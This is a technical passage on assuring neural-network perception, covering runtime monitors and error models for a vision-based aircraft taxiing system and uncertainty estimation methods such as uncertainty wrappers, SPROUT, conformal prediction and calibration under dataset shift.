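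Using the network's own features also has a weakness. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that the network can produce similar features for very different images. If it has learned to ignore something that matters, such as a faint second line, an image with that line will have features similar to those in the Gaussian process's training data. The compression step can also discard important features.

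### From the position error to the 2-metre band

An accurate position estimate doesn't keep the aircraft near the centreline by itself, so in 2020 Asaadi and colleagues modelled the aircraft's movement as well. They used a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain variables that repeats at each time step, with arrows showing which variables directly affect which others. (It is a probability model, not a neural network.) They wanted the probability that the true distance from the centreline is less than 2 metres. The variables are:

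- The true position, which is unknown during taxiing and has nine possible states. Seven of these are strips within 2 metres of the centreline, and the other two cover the rest of the runway on each side.
- The network's position estimate, with six states.
- The network's heading estimate, with three states, divided at 3 degrees to the left and right.
- The camera image.
- A yes-or-no variable for whether the image is an outlier, supplied by an out-of-distribution detector.

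The true position at one time step depends on the true position, the position estimate and the heading estimate at the previous step. These dependencies represent the aircraft's inertia and the controller's response to the estimates. The true position also depends on the current image and on whether the detector has flagged that image.

Each step lasts 0.33 seconds, and the model looks six steps ahead, or about two seconds. The researchers based this period on the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit. At each step, they add up the probabilities of the seven inner states. In the illustrated test scenario, the sum was about 95 per cent.

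The probabilities linking one step to the next come from simulated taxi runs. There are $9 \times 6 \times 3 = 162$ combinations of previous position and estimates, and each needs its own probabilities for the nine new positions. If all of the roughly 37,000 images used for the whole model went into estimating these probabilities, the average combination had around 230 examples. Rare combinations, such as being far from the line with a badly wrong estimate, must have had far fewer.

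The researchers first used the Gaussian process to relate the current image to the true position, but it required too much computation for images. They replaced it with 280 decision trees. Each tree uses a series of simple tests to sort an image into one of the nine position states, and together the trees produce a probability for each state. The Gaussian process predicts how wrong the network is, whereas the trees estimate the aircraft's position directly from the image, so the outside model in effect contains a second perception system.

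The claim that the aircraft is inside the 2-metre band fails when the model gives a probability of 30 per cent or more that it is outside. The researchers and their industrial partners chose this threshold by engineering judgement, to avoid runway overruns without stopping the aircraft too often.

Asaadi and colleagues count it as an advantage that the model returns a uniform distribution over positions when its inputs differ from the data used to build it. However, seven of the nine states lie inside the band, so a uniform distribution gives only a 2/9, or 22 per cent, chance of being outside. This is below the 30 per cent threshold, so the claim would still hold when the model's output gives no information about the position. The detector or the trees might raise the probability above the threshold in practice, but the rule doesn't ensure it.

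### What the outside model caught and missed

The researchers compared the outside model with the network's own estimates in conditions that neither had been trained on. Sensitivity is the share of cases inside the band that a method correctly classifies as inside. Specificity is the share of cases outside the band that it correctly classifies as outside, so low specificity means missed violations.

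| Network trained in | Test condition | Sensitivity, network | Specificity, network | Sensitivity, outside model | Specificity, outside model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7.30 am | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10.15 am | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7.30 am | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear weather | Overcast, 12.15 pm | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
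| Clear weather | Clear, 11.45 am | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

The difference is largest in the overcast midday case, where the network missed 99 per cent of violations and the outside model missed 1 per cent. But the outside model also raised false alarms in 20 per cent of the cases where the aircraft was inside the band. If the aircraft were inside the band in 900 of 1,000 cases, the outside model would flag 99 of the 100 violations and raise 180 false alarms, so nearly two thirds of its warnings would be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable if a warning slows the aircraft, but less so if every warning stops it on an active runway.

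Part of this difference may come from the thresholds. The network counts as reporting a violation only if it estimates a distance of at least 2 metres, while a 30 per cent probability is enough for the outside model. Lowering the network's threshold to 1.5 metres, for example, would also catch more violations and raise more false alarms. Asaadi and colleagues suspect that the network's estimates are biased in the conditions where it missed most violations, and a lower threshold could partly correct for that. The thresholds can't explain the three cases with the afternoon-trained network, because there the outside model was better on both measures.

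The perfect scores in those cases are hard to interpret because the published table doesn't give the number of test images. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a method misses fewer than 1 in 100 violations, a tester needs 299 independent violations, and the method must catch all of them.

### How non-intrusive the two methods are

Both methods are non-intrusive in the sense that neither changes the network's training or weights, but they need different things from the supplier. The Gaussian process needs read access to an internal layer, and the researchers built it partly from samples of the network's training data. Networks usually make smaller errors on images they trained on, so a Gaussian process that learns from these errors may underestimate errors on new images from the same conditions.

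Building the Bayesian network requires only images, the component's outputs and the true positions, so the researchers could do it without the component's training data, although they drew images from the same simulated conditions. The main requirement is the true position for each of tens of thousands of images. The simulator supplied these positions automatically, but on a real runway someone would have to measure them with a separate, more accurate instrument.

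The aircraft's behaviour does change, because the system uses the threshold and a simple model of overrun risk to choose between stopping, slowing down and continuing. These commands could make the outside model less accurate, because the researchers built it from taxi runs at constant speed and a braking aircraft moves differently from one time step to the next. An assessor should therefore test the aircraft with the commands switched on, as well as testing the network and the outside model separately.

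### Replacing TaxiNet with a table of its errors

An engineer can also analyse the closed loop before the aircraft moves. TaxiNet is a 24-layer network that Boeing uses in an experimental centreline-tracking system. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network with a table that gives the probability of each network estimate for each true state of the aircraft. They then calculated how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway by moving more than 8 metres from the centreline, or to turn more than 35 degrees from it.

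They first divided position into five classes and heading into three. They then ran the network on 11,108 labelled images from their industrial partner and counted how often it confused one class with another. For heading, the results were:

| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
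| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The researchers combined this table, and a similar one for position, with simple step-by-step models of the controller and the aircraft. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

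Estimation errors can build up over the first two steering commands. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. The network often reads a straight heading as left, and with the published probabilities the controller steers right 26.6 per cent of the time. After that turn, the aircraft is right of the line and pointing right. The controller then has a 3.7 per cent chance of steering right again, mostly because the network reads the right heading as left, and in this model a second right turn exceeds the heading limit. The probability of exceeding the limit in this way is therefore about 1 per cent after two commands.

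Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong, using rules about the values of its internal neurons. Unlike the table of errors, which needs only the network's outputs, this check needs read access to the network. It passed 82.1 per cent of the images, and accuracy on those rose from 70 to 76 per cent for heading and from 62 to 66 per cent for position. With the check, the chance of exceeding the heading limit after two commands falls to about 0.4 per cent. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and in the published model it aborts after ten failures in a row.

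The reported probability of aborting is very small because the analysis treats each new image as an independent draw, which makes the probability of ten failures in a row about three in 100 million. But successive frames are not independent, and if glare makes one fail, the next will probably fail too. The whole chain has the same problem, since it treats estimation errors at successive steps as independent once the true state is known. A network that repeatedly reads the heading as left because of a shadow could steer the aircraft off the taxiway much sooner than calculated.

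The analysis also assumes that the test images are independent samples from the conditions in service and that these conditions don't change. The data is sparsest near the edges of the taxiway, where mistakes matter most. Only 398 images came from the far left, and the network placed the aircraft on the centreline in 152 of them.

To allow for limited data, the researchers calculated confidence intervals for the results, but within a two-hour limit they could do this for only four time steps. They also left out transitions that never occurred in the data. The network never read a left heading as right in 2,101 images, but the true rate of this error could be as high as 0.14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

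Pasareanu's presentation of this work, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, responds to the concern about unrepresentative data by describing the method as an average-case analysis, on the grounds that the system should be safe at least in the average case. This makes the analysis a useful minimum test, but an average can hide poor performance in particular conditions. In a later study of TaxiNet, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the dataset into bright and dark images. The network classified heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright images but only 54 per cent of the dark ones.

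They then calculated the probability of an unsafe state over two periods of 20 steps each. Each result is for the worst starting distribution in which the aircraft has at least a 90 per cent probability of being on the centreline and pointing straight. The probability of an unsafe state is 3 per cent in bright light throughout and 55 per cent in the dark. Pooling the images gives 31 per cent, which is wrong for both conditions. The pooled calculation in effect picks bright or dark conditions afresh at each step, but darkness on a real taxiway lasts for the whole run.

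Watson and colleagues also bound the risk when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. If each period has an error probability of at most $\epsilon$, the probability of an error across $k$ periods, in any order, is at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$. With $\epsilon$ at 1 per cent and ten periods, the bound is 9.6 per cent. It holds only if the aircraft's likely positions at the end of each period also satisfy the starting condition for the next. Otherwise, a dark stretch could leave the aircraft near the edge when the next period begins. The engineer also needs a separate dataset for every relevant condition, which again requires knowing what those conditions are.

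### Allowing for any output from the network

A worst-case analysis does not require an estimate of the network's error rate. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues model only the controller and the aircraft, and assume the network can output anything at any time. They then compute which sequences of outputs keep the aircraft safe.

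The method generates every possible behaviour of the controller and aircraft, and marks those that end in an unsafe state. It then hides everything except the network's outputs. If any behaviour consistent with a sequence of outputs ends in an unsafe state, the method forbids that sequence. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on the network that still guarantees safety.

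With three position classes and three heading classes, the controller and aircraft together have 99 states, while the assumption has seven. With 101 position classes, they have 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the computation takes 82 seconds. The assumption is therefore small enough to run on the aircraft as a monitor, which triggers a fail-safe response when the network produces a forbidden sequence.

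Such a monitor can guarantee safety without observing the true position because, in this model, the steering commands alone determine how the aircraft moves. The monitor apparently infers the position from the known starting point and the commands so far, as in dead reckoning. Its seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. A crosswind or a slipping wheel would break this correspondence, and the published model includes neither. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the model of the aircraft, though not on the network's accuracy.

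The monitor that provides the guarantee can also stop the aircraft from completing its task. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the table of TaxiNet's errors to calculate the probability that the monitor would intervene during a run. This probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although it rises much more slowly for a more accurate network. The aircraft would be safe in the model but would abort almost every long taxi run.

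The same analysis can produce requirements for the network itself. For example, if the aircraft is right of the line and pointing right, the network may also report a central position with a right heading, or a position on the right with a straight heading, because both lead to a safe command. An assessor can test an existing network against this looser requirement, which allows harmless errors. The researchers also propose using it as a training objective, which would be an intrusive use.

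### SYSAI and the search for unsafe conditions

NASA's SYSAI framework works with complete simulated taxi runs instead of a simplified model. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann apply SYSAI to two trained networks that they received from the system's designers and left unchanged. The framework fits a statistical model that predicts the result of a run from conditions such as the starting position, heading and time of day, then uses this model to choose the next run.

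Each simulator run takes about three minutes, so the choice of conditions to test matters. SYSAI concentrates on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe results, because the engineer learns most about the boundary's location from runs there. In one analysis, it mapped which combinations of starting position and heading would take the aircraft more than 40 feet from the centreline.

This is an efficient way to find dangerous conditions, but the share of failed runs does not estimate the failure rate, because the framework is designed to favour difficult cases. An engineer could estimate the rate from random runs instead. A bound of 1 in 1,000 would require 2,995 runs without a failure, which would take about six days on one simulator.

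The search found that the success rate of one network, trained only on images from 9 am, dropped after 2 pm, when the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway. This led He and Schumann to write a rule for the monitor that restricts operation to certain hours. However, the rule in their published list allows operation until 2.30 pm, half an hour after the drop begins.

The experiments also simulated dirt on the camera lens. One network performed better overall but failed when the dirt covered certain parts of the image. The other was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor can therefore switch networks when dirt appears in a critical area, or hand over to a conventional backup if neither network is suitable.

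Both networks had noticeable errors when tested on their own. One was slightly biased on one side of the centreline, and the other made large errors far out on the opposite side. The aircraft still performed satisfactorily with either network because the controller tolerated these errors, so judging the networks only by their position errors would have been too pessimistic. In the TaxiNet model, however, a few unlucky estimates are enough to cause a violation.

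### Assuring the assurance model

Each of these methods relies on a new model that can itself be wrong. The Gaussian process needed a test of its coverage, and the Bayesian network needed a test of its sensitivity and specificity. Asaadi and colleagues suggest applying their method to the Bayesian network, with sensitivity and specificity as the assurance measures. They leave other parts of the problem for future work, including checking that the software implements the model correctly and that the model agrees with the rest of the assurance case.

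An assessor can avoid an endless series of models, each assessing the one before it, by testing the outside model directly on labelled data, as in any other failure-rate test. Simulators make the necessary violations easy to produce, but the results apply to a real runway only as far as the simulated images resemble real ones.

Inspection can also help if the model is simple enough. A reader can check, line by line, the TaxiNet model's rules for how the aircraft moves, and would notice that they leave out crosswinds. Asaadi and colleagues similarly describe the Bayesian network as relatively simple and open to inspection and formal verification. This is plausible for its handful of variables and arrows, but less so for the 280 decision trees, which learned from images much as the original network did.

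The network and the trees may also fail on the same inputs, because both used images from one simulator and any unrealistic feature of its runway markings would affect both. An assessor would need to know what share of the network's missed violations the outside model also misses, which the sensitivity and specificity table doesn't measure directly. In the overcast midday test, this share can't have been more than about 1 per cent, because the network missed nearly every violation and the outside model caught 99 per cent of them. For the afternoon-trained network, the published scores imply no joint misses, but all those tests used images from the same simulator.

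## Attaching an uncertainty figure to each output

The Gaussian process gave each of the runway network's estimates its own uncertainty figure. With such a figure, a car could slow down early when its classifier has probably misread a road sign. Engineers can also use other methods to compute the figure outside a finished network, or train a network to produce it.

An uncertainty figure is calibrated if it matches how often the network is wrong, so that about a tenth of the outputs with a stated uncertainty of 10 per cent are errors. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a classifier that is wrong 8 per cent of the time and states an uncertainty of 8 per cent for every output is perfectly calibrated, but its figure doesn't distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones.

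### The uncertainty wrapper

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the uncertainty wrapper, developed at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering research institute. The wrapper treats the network as a black box and uses features of the situation, such as rain, darkness or distance, to estimate the probability that an output is wrong. These features can come from sources the network doesn't use, such as a rain sensor.

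The wrapper relies on a decision tree. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how an engineer builds it:

1. Run the network on labelled data, and record the features of each case and whether the output was correct.
2. Learn a tree that divides the cases into groups with similar error rates, for example by rain and then by distance. The final groups are the leaves of the tree.
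3. Sort a second labelled dataset into the leaves and count the errors in each. This dataset has to represent the intended use. It must also be new to the tree, because a tree partly fits chance patterns in the data it learned from.
4. Give each leaf an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen confidence level.

In operation, the wrapper finds the leaf for the current situation and returns that leaf's bound. Domain experts can read the tree and judge whether its divisions make sense.

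Suppose a leaf contains $n$ independent cases, of which $k$ are errors. The upper bound at confidence $1-\delta$ is the error rate $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

With no errors, the bound reduces to the zero-failure formula for testing. With 2 errors in 500 cases, the observed error rate is 0.4 per cent and the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is about 1.3 per cent. If the true error rate equalled that bound, the chances of seeing zero, one or two errors would be 0.18, 1.15 and 3.66 per cent, which add up to 5 per cent. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent raises the bound to about 2.2 per cent.

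The confidence level applies to each leaf's bound separately. In a tree with 100 leaves and 95 per cent bounds, an average of up to five bounds could be too low. With 99.9 per cent bounds, the chance that any of the 100 is too low is at most 10 per cent.

The wrapper also estimates the probability $s$ that the input lies outside the operational design domain, for example from the car's location. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) presents a related safety argument, which assumes the worst case, that the network fails on every such input. The total is then $u(1-s)+s$, where $u$ is the leaf's bound. A 10 per cent chance of being outside the domain would raise the figure for the leaf above from 1.3 to about 11 per cent. Data alone usually can't supply $s$ over a system's lifetime, so Kläs and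 colleagues also use cautious expert estimates.

### What the wrapper achieved on traffic signs and blood cells

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested the method on German traffic signs. A network classified series of ten images taken as a car approached a sign. The researchers had added rain, lens dirt and other defects to the images. The network misclassified 7.89 per cent of them. Taking a majority vote over the classifications so far in each series reduced the error rate to 5.57 per cent on average, and to 3.69 per cent by the tenth image.

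The result of the vote needs its own uncertainty figure. Multiplying the figures for the individual images was highly overconfident in the tests because the images' errors aren't independent. Dirt on the lens, for example, affects the whole series. A second tree instead also uses features of the series, such as the share of images that agree with the vote. With this tree, about 66 per cent of cases had the lowest available uncertainty, 0.72 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence.

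Groß and colleagues evaluated the figures with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between a stated probability and what happened. Part of this score depends only on how often the network is wrong. For single images that part was 0.0726, and the wrapper lowered the score by 0.0075, about a tenth of that part, by distinguishing correct outputs from incorrect ones. With voting and the series features, the reduction was 0.018 out of 0.0526, or about a third. The single-image figures were well calibrated, but the weather and image defects did little to predict which images the network would misread.

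The stated confidence of 99.9 per cent is probably too high, because the binomial bound assumes independent cases. The calibration data came from 392 series, each in 28 simulated settings with ten images per setting, which makes about 110,000 images but at most 392 different signs. If all images of a sign counted as one case, a leaf with two thirds of the signs would contain about 260 cases, and its bound would be 2.6 per cent even with no errors. The simulated settings add some information, so the appropriate bound is presumably between 0.72 and about 2.6 per cent.

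Decision trees also produce sudden jumps in the uncertainty estimate. A pedestrian at 14.9 metres can fall in a different leaf from one at 15.1 metres and get a very different uncertainty. Gerber and colleagues tried five alternatives for pedestrian detection in a driving simulator. All five softened the jumps but were harder to interpret and needed more computation. Random forests, which average many trees, looked most promising on the Brier score.

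The figures can also be useful when added together. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, put wrappers around four small networks that identify types of blood cell. Their lower estimate of the number of lymphocytes is the sum of the certainties of all cells labelled as lymphocytes. Their upper estimate is the number of cells with that label plus the sum of the uncertainties of all the others. If a network labels 40,000 of 65,000 cells as lymphocytes with 1 per cent uncertainty each, and the other 25,000 have 0.4 per cent each, the lymphocyte share is between 60.9 and 61.7 per cent. Here too the cases aren't independent, because the 2.3 million cells used for calibration came from only 33 donors.

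### Rejecting outputs with SPROUT

SPROUT, from the University of Florence, decides whether to accept or reject each output of a classifier. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, introduced it, and Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, extended it and tested it more widely. It combines up to nine uncertainty measures:

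- Two use the classifier's own probabilities. One is 1 minus the highest probability, and the other is the entropy, which is largest when all classes are equally likely.
- Two check whether the input looks unusual, either because its feature values fall outside their normal ranges or because an autoencoder reconstructs it poorly.
- One is the entropy of a separate, simple probabilistic classifier.
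- Three measure whether other classifiers agree with the output.
- One measures how many similar training examples the classifier puts in the same class.

A second classifier, the adjudicator, takes these numbers and predicts whether the output is wrong. For tabular data, Khokhar and colleagues trained it on the results of nine classifiers on 26 datasets, more than 13 million rows, and tested it on five other datasets. They rotated the datasets to produce five versions. An engineer can therefore reuse the adjudicator on a new problem, although most of the uncertainty measures need training data from that problem.

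SPROUT's best result was with logistic regression on SDN20, a network-intrusion dataset. The classifier was wrong 22.63 per cent of the time. SPROUT rejected 22.64 per cent of its outputs, including every error, so only one output in 10,000 was rejected despite being correct. On photographs of food, SPROUT reduced the errors of the image network AlexNet from 16.69 to 3.28 per cent. It caught almost all errors on CIFAR-10 but only a small share of those on datasets of flowers and facial expressions. On another intrusion dataset, it rejected about as many of the neural network TabNet's outputs as there were errors, but many errors still got through, so a good part of the rejected outputs must have been correct. SPROUT was also weaker with classifiers trained without labels, since its checkers then had no labels either.

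SPROUT probably succeeds largely because of the classifiers it uses as checkers. For labelled tables, the measures that compare the output with other classifiers account for 87 per cent of the adjudicator's feature importance. The checkers include XGBoost, which is usually much more accurate on tables than logistic regression. If a checker gets nearly everything right on SDN20, comparing its output with the wrapped classifier's will expose nearly every error, but the engineer could then use the checker instead. A fairer test of SPROUT is to wrap the best available classifier.

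The published definition of the checker measure is also inconsistent. Khokhar and colleagues describe a value of 1 as high confidence that the output is correct, yet their formula gives 1 when the checker agrees but is completely unsure. The adjudicator can learn either convention, but a person reading the value directly could interpret it the wrong way round.

Unlike the uncertainty wrapper, SPROUT gives no bound on the errors that remain. An engineer has to test the classifier and SPROUT together, on data from the conditions of use, to find out how many errors remain.

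### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a range or set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. In the split version, the engineer does not change the trained network and sets aside labelled cases for calibration. Let $f(x)$ be the network's estimate for input $x$, and let $\alpha$ be the permitted share of misses.

1. Choose a score that is larger when the network does worse. For a distance estimate, this can be the absolute error $|y-f(x)|$, where $y$ is the true distance.
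2. Compute the score for each of $n$ calibration cases and sort the scores.
3. Let $q$ be the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score would be at most $q$. For the distance estimate, this is the interval from $f(x)-q$ to $f(x)+q$.

With 999 calibration cases and a 5 per cent error level, the 950th smallest calibration error sets the range, because $1000\times0.95=950$. If that error is 1.4 metres, every estimate gets a range of plus or minus 1.4 metres.

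The method works because the new case is no different in kind from the calibration cases. Put its score together with the 999 others. If there are no ties, it is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. The range contains the true distance exactly when the new score is no larger than the 950th calibration score, which happens when its rank is 950 or lower. The probability of this is 950 in 1,000. In general, when there are no ties,

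$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr(\text{the range contains } y) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Without ties, average coverage in this example is exactly 95 per cent, because $1000\times0.95$ is a whole number. Ties can only raise it. This result holds even if the network is inaccurate, but a worse network gives wider ranges.

For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the true class. If $q$ is 0.92, the method returns every class with a probability of at least 8 per cent. For a dirty road sign, these might be "stop" and "give way". A larger set of classes indicates more uncertainty.

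A fixed range of 1.4 metres is too wide for clear images and too narrow for difficult ones. The engineer can instead divide each error by an estimate of how hard the image is, such as the Gaussian process's standard deviation, and multiply $q$ by the new image's estimate. The ranges then vary with the image, and the average guarantee holds even if the standard deviations are wrong.

### Limits of the conformal guarantee

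The argument about ranks requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent samples from one operational profile are exchangeable, but video frames from a single taxi run are not, nor are calibration images from clear days and a new image in fog. The guarantee doesn't apply in those cases, and the method includes no check that would alert the engineer.

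The 95 per cent coverage is also an average over many possible calibration sets. For any one set of 999 cases, long-run coverage will usually be between about 93.6 and 96.3 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that coverage is at least 95 per cent, an engineer would have to use roughly the 961st smallest score instead of the 950th.

Coverage can also differ greatly between inputs. If 90 per cent of images are clear and the rest are foggy, average coverage is still 95 per cent when the ranges contain the true distance for 99 per cent of the clear images but only 59 per cent of the foggy ones.

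A 95 per cent guarantee for each individual input would be better, but a known impossibility result rules this out for continuous inputs, where no exact input has a positive probability of occurring. A method that guaranteed 95 per cent coverage at every input, whatever the distribution of the data, would have to return ranges of infinite average length at almost every input.

This is because a calibration set of 999 cases has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing a small region around one input that contains a millionth of the probability. A second world could be identical except that, inside this region, the true answers are spread over thousands of kilometres. The calibration data would almost always look the same in both worlds, so a method that covers 95 per cent of the region's answers in the second world must also return enormous ranges there in the first. Since the spread can be arbitrarily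 large, no finite range is wide enough.

An engineer can obtain a guarantee for each of a limited number of situations, such as rain or fog, by calibrating separately for each one. This is possible because each situation has a positive probability. Each needs at least 19 calibration cases to give a finite range at the 95 per cent level, and many more to give a stable one. The situations resemble the leaves of an uncertainty wrapper, and this method also does not control differences within a situation.

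Conformal prediction also doesn't measure how often a single answer is right. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 sets miss the true class, and a system accepts an output only when the set contains one class. If 400 sets contain one class and all 50 misses are among them, 12.5 per cent of the accepted outputs are wrong. An uncertainty wrapper estimates this kind of error directly. In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods and a combination of them. They found the wrapper's figures the most reliable for single answers, a task that conformal prediction was not designed for, while the combination was best at producing sets that adapt to the input. The comparison comes from the group that develops the wrapper, so independent replication would be valuable.

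### Building uncertainty into the network

Developers who control the training have other options. An ordinary network has one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network (which is unrelated to the dynamic Bayesian network for the taxiing aircraft) has a probability distribution over the weights $w$, given the training data $D$. Its prediction averages over this distribution, in practice by running the network with $T$ random samples of the weights:

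$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(y\mid x,w_t).$$

If the sampled networks give different results, the output is uncertain. The exact distribution over the weights is far too complicated to compute for a large network, so a common approximation learns a mean and a spread for each weight. This would roughly double the runway network's two million parameters.

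Dropout is an approximation that requires less computation. During training, it randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step, which reduces the network's reliance on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. If they keep it on, repeated runs on one image give different answers, and the spread of the answers serves as the uncertainty figure.

An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, usually from different random starting weights. If five networks estimate the distance to the centreline as 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 metres, their average is 1.1 metres and the spread shows some disagreement. But networks trained on similar images can all give the same wrong answer. Gerber and colleagues note that Bayesian networks and ensembles require a lot of computation and generally lack statistical guarantees.

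Evidential training needs only one run per input. For each of $K$ classes, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$. The class probabilities and the uncertainty are

$$p_k=\frac{e_k+1}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S},\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1).$$

With three classes and evidence of 27, 0 and 0, the uncertainty is 0.1 and the leading class has a probability of 93 per cent. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1. CUBICS applies the same kind of formula to counts of successes and failures, so an evidence value of 27 represents 27 real observations. An evidential network instead learns to produce its evidence values through its training objective. Developers choose how strongly that objective penalises evidence for the wrong classes, so the uncertainty partly reflects their choice.

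Simpler changes to training are meant only to improve calibration. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100 per cent, and entropy regularisation penalises very confident predictions. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence.

### Temperature scaling and other borderline cases

Temperature scaling corrects an overconfident or underconfident classifier. The engineer divides the network's raw class scores $z$ by a constant $T$ before converting them into probabilities, $p=\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$, and chooses the $T$ that best fits a labelled validation set. If a network gives two classes raw scores of 4 and 2, the first gets a probability of 88 per cent. With $T=2$ this falls to 73 per cent. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

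This method is non-intrusive because it changes only how the component processes the network's output. The engineer doesn't need the raw scores, since dividing the logarithms of the original probabilities by $T$ gives the same result. A supplier could also get identical probabilities by dividing the weights and biases of the final layer by $T$, but that version is intrusive by definition because it changes the learned model's weights.

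The last-layer Laplace approximation treats the trained weights of the final layer as the most probable ones and places a Gaussian distribution around them. The curvature of the training loss determines its width: if small changes to a weight barely affect the loss, the data says little about that weight and the distribution is wide. For a distance estimate, the predicted variance is

$$\sigma^2+\phi(x)^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi(x),$$

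where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data, $\phi(x)$ is the vector of activations entering the final layer and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights. Nobody has to retrain anything or alter a stored weight, so the method is non-intrusive. It does need read access, and usually the training data to compute the curvature. With 512 activations and one output, $\Sigma$ has about 262,000 entries. The method can't detect a difference between images that the earlier layers have already discarded, a weakness it shares with the Gaussian process on the taxiing aircraft.

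Keeping dropout on after training is harder to classify as intrusive or non-intrusive. It is intrusive if developers add dropout to the training to obtain uncertainty figures. If the supplier already trained the network with dropout for other reasons, an engineer can switch it back on without changing the training or the weights. The engineer still needs more than read access, because each run then uses a randomly reduced version of the network.

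If the original network still supplies the answer and the random runs supply only its uncertainty, earlier test results for the network remain valid. If the system uses the average of the random runs instead, its answers change, and the engineer has to measure their failure rate again. The same applies to the Laplace approximation if its average replaces the original prediction.

### Comparing the two approaches under changed conditions

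A fair comparison has to include data unlike the calibration data, since calibration often gets worse on such data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025) trained 420 models for eight image-classification tasks to compare five ways of training (ordinary training, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, the two combined, and focal loss) and ten ways of calibrating a finished model. The test conditions included new hospital scanners, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new locations.

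The researchers used expected calibration error and the Brier score. To calculate expected calibration error, they grouped predictions by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If predictions with about 90 per cent confidence are right only 80 per cent of the time, that group has a gap of 10 percentage points.

Without later calibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest calibration error under changed conditions on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of those the error was half that of ordinary training. After calibration of the finished models, no special training method consistently beat ordinary training. An engineer who can calibrate the outputs of a supplier's network therefore loses little if the developers didn't train it for calibration.

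The most effective correction for a single model was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration set. The added photographs amounted to about a tenth of the set's size. Temperature scaling with them did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for changed conditions, but it often made calibration worse in familiar conditions.

Temperature scaling shows this trade-off clearly because it adjusts only one number. Suppose a network's average confidence is 90 per cent, and it is right 90 per cent of the time in familiar conditions but only 70 per cent in new ones. Lowering its average confidence to 80 per cent would leave it 10 points underconfident in familiar conditions and 10 points overconfident in new ones. Confusing texture images probably have this effect by raising the temperature. The engineer has to decide which mismatch is worse for the application.

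Two changes to how developers build the component did clearly help. Networks that started from a large pretrained model were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, whichever calibration method was used afterwards. Ensembles of three networks also did better than single networks. Under changed conditions, ensembles did best when each network was calibrated before averaging, without the texture images, which often made ensembles worse. Combining ensembles with pretrained models gave the best results overall. An ensemble leaves its member networks unchanged, but an engineer with one delivered network and no training data can't build an ensemble.

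In their 2025 study, Roschewitz and colleagues did not compare Bayesian training methods, and none of their five training methods was evidential. They cite a 2023 comparison by Seligmann and colleagues in which ensembles were more robust under changed conditions than any single Bayesian method. Another study they cite found that ensembles are not always better calibrated than their members. The 2025 results support calibrating a finished network over using a special calibration loss, but they don't settle how calibrating afterward compares with Bayesian or evidential training.

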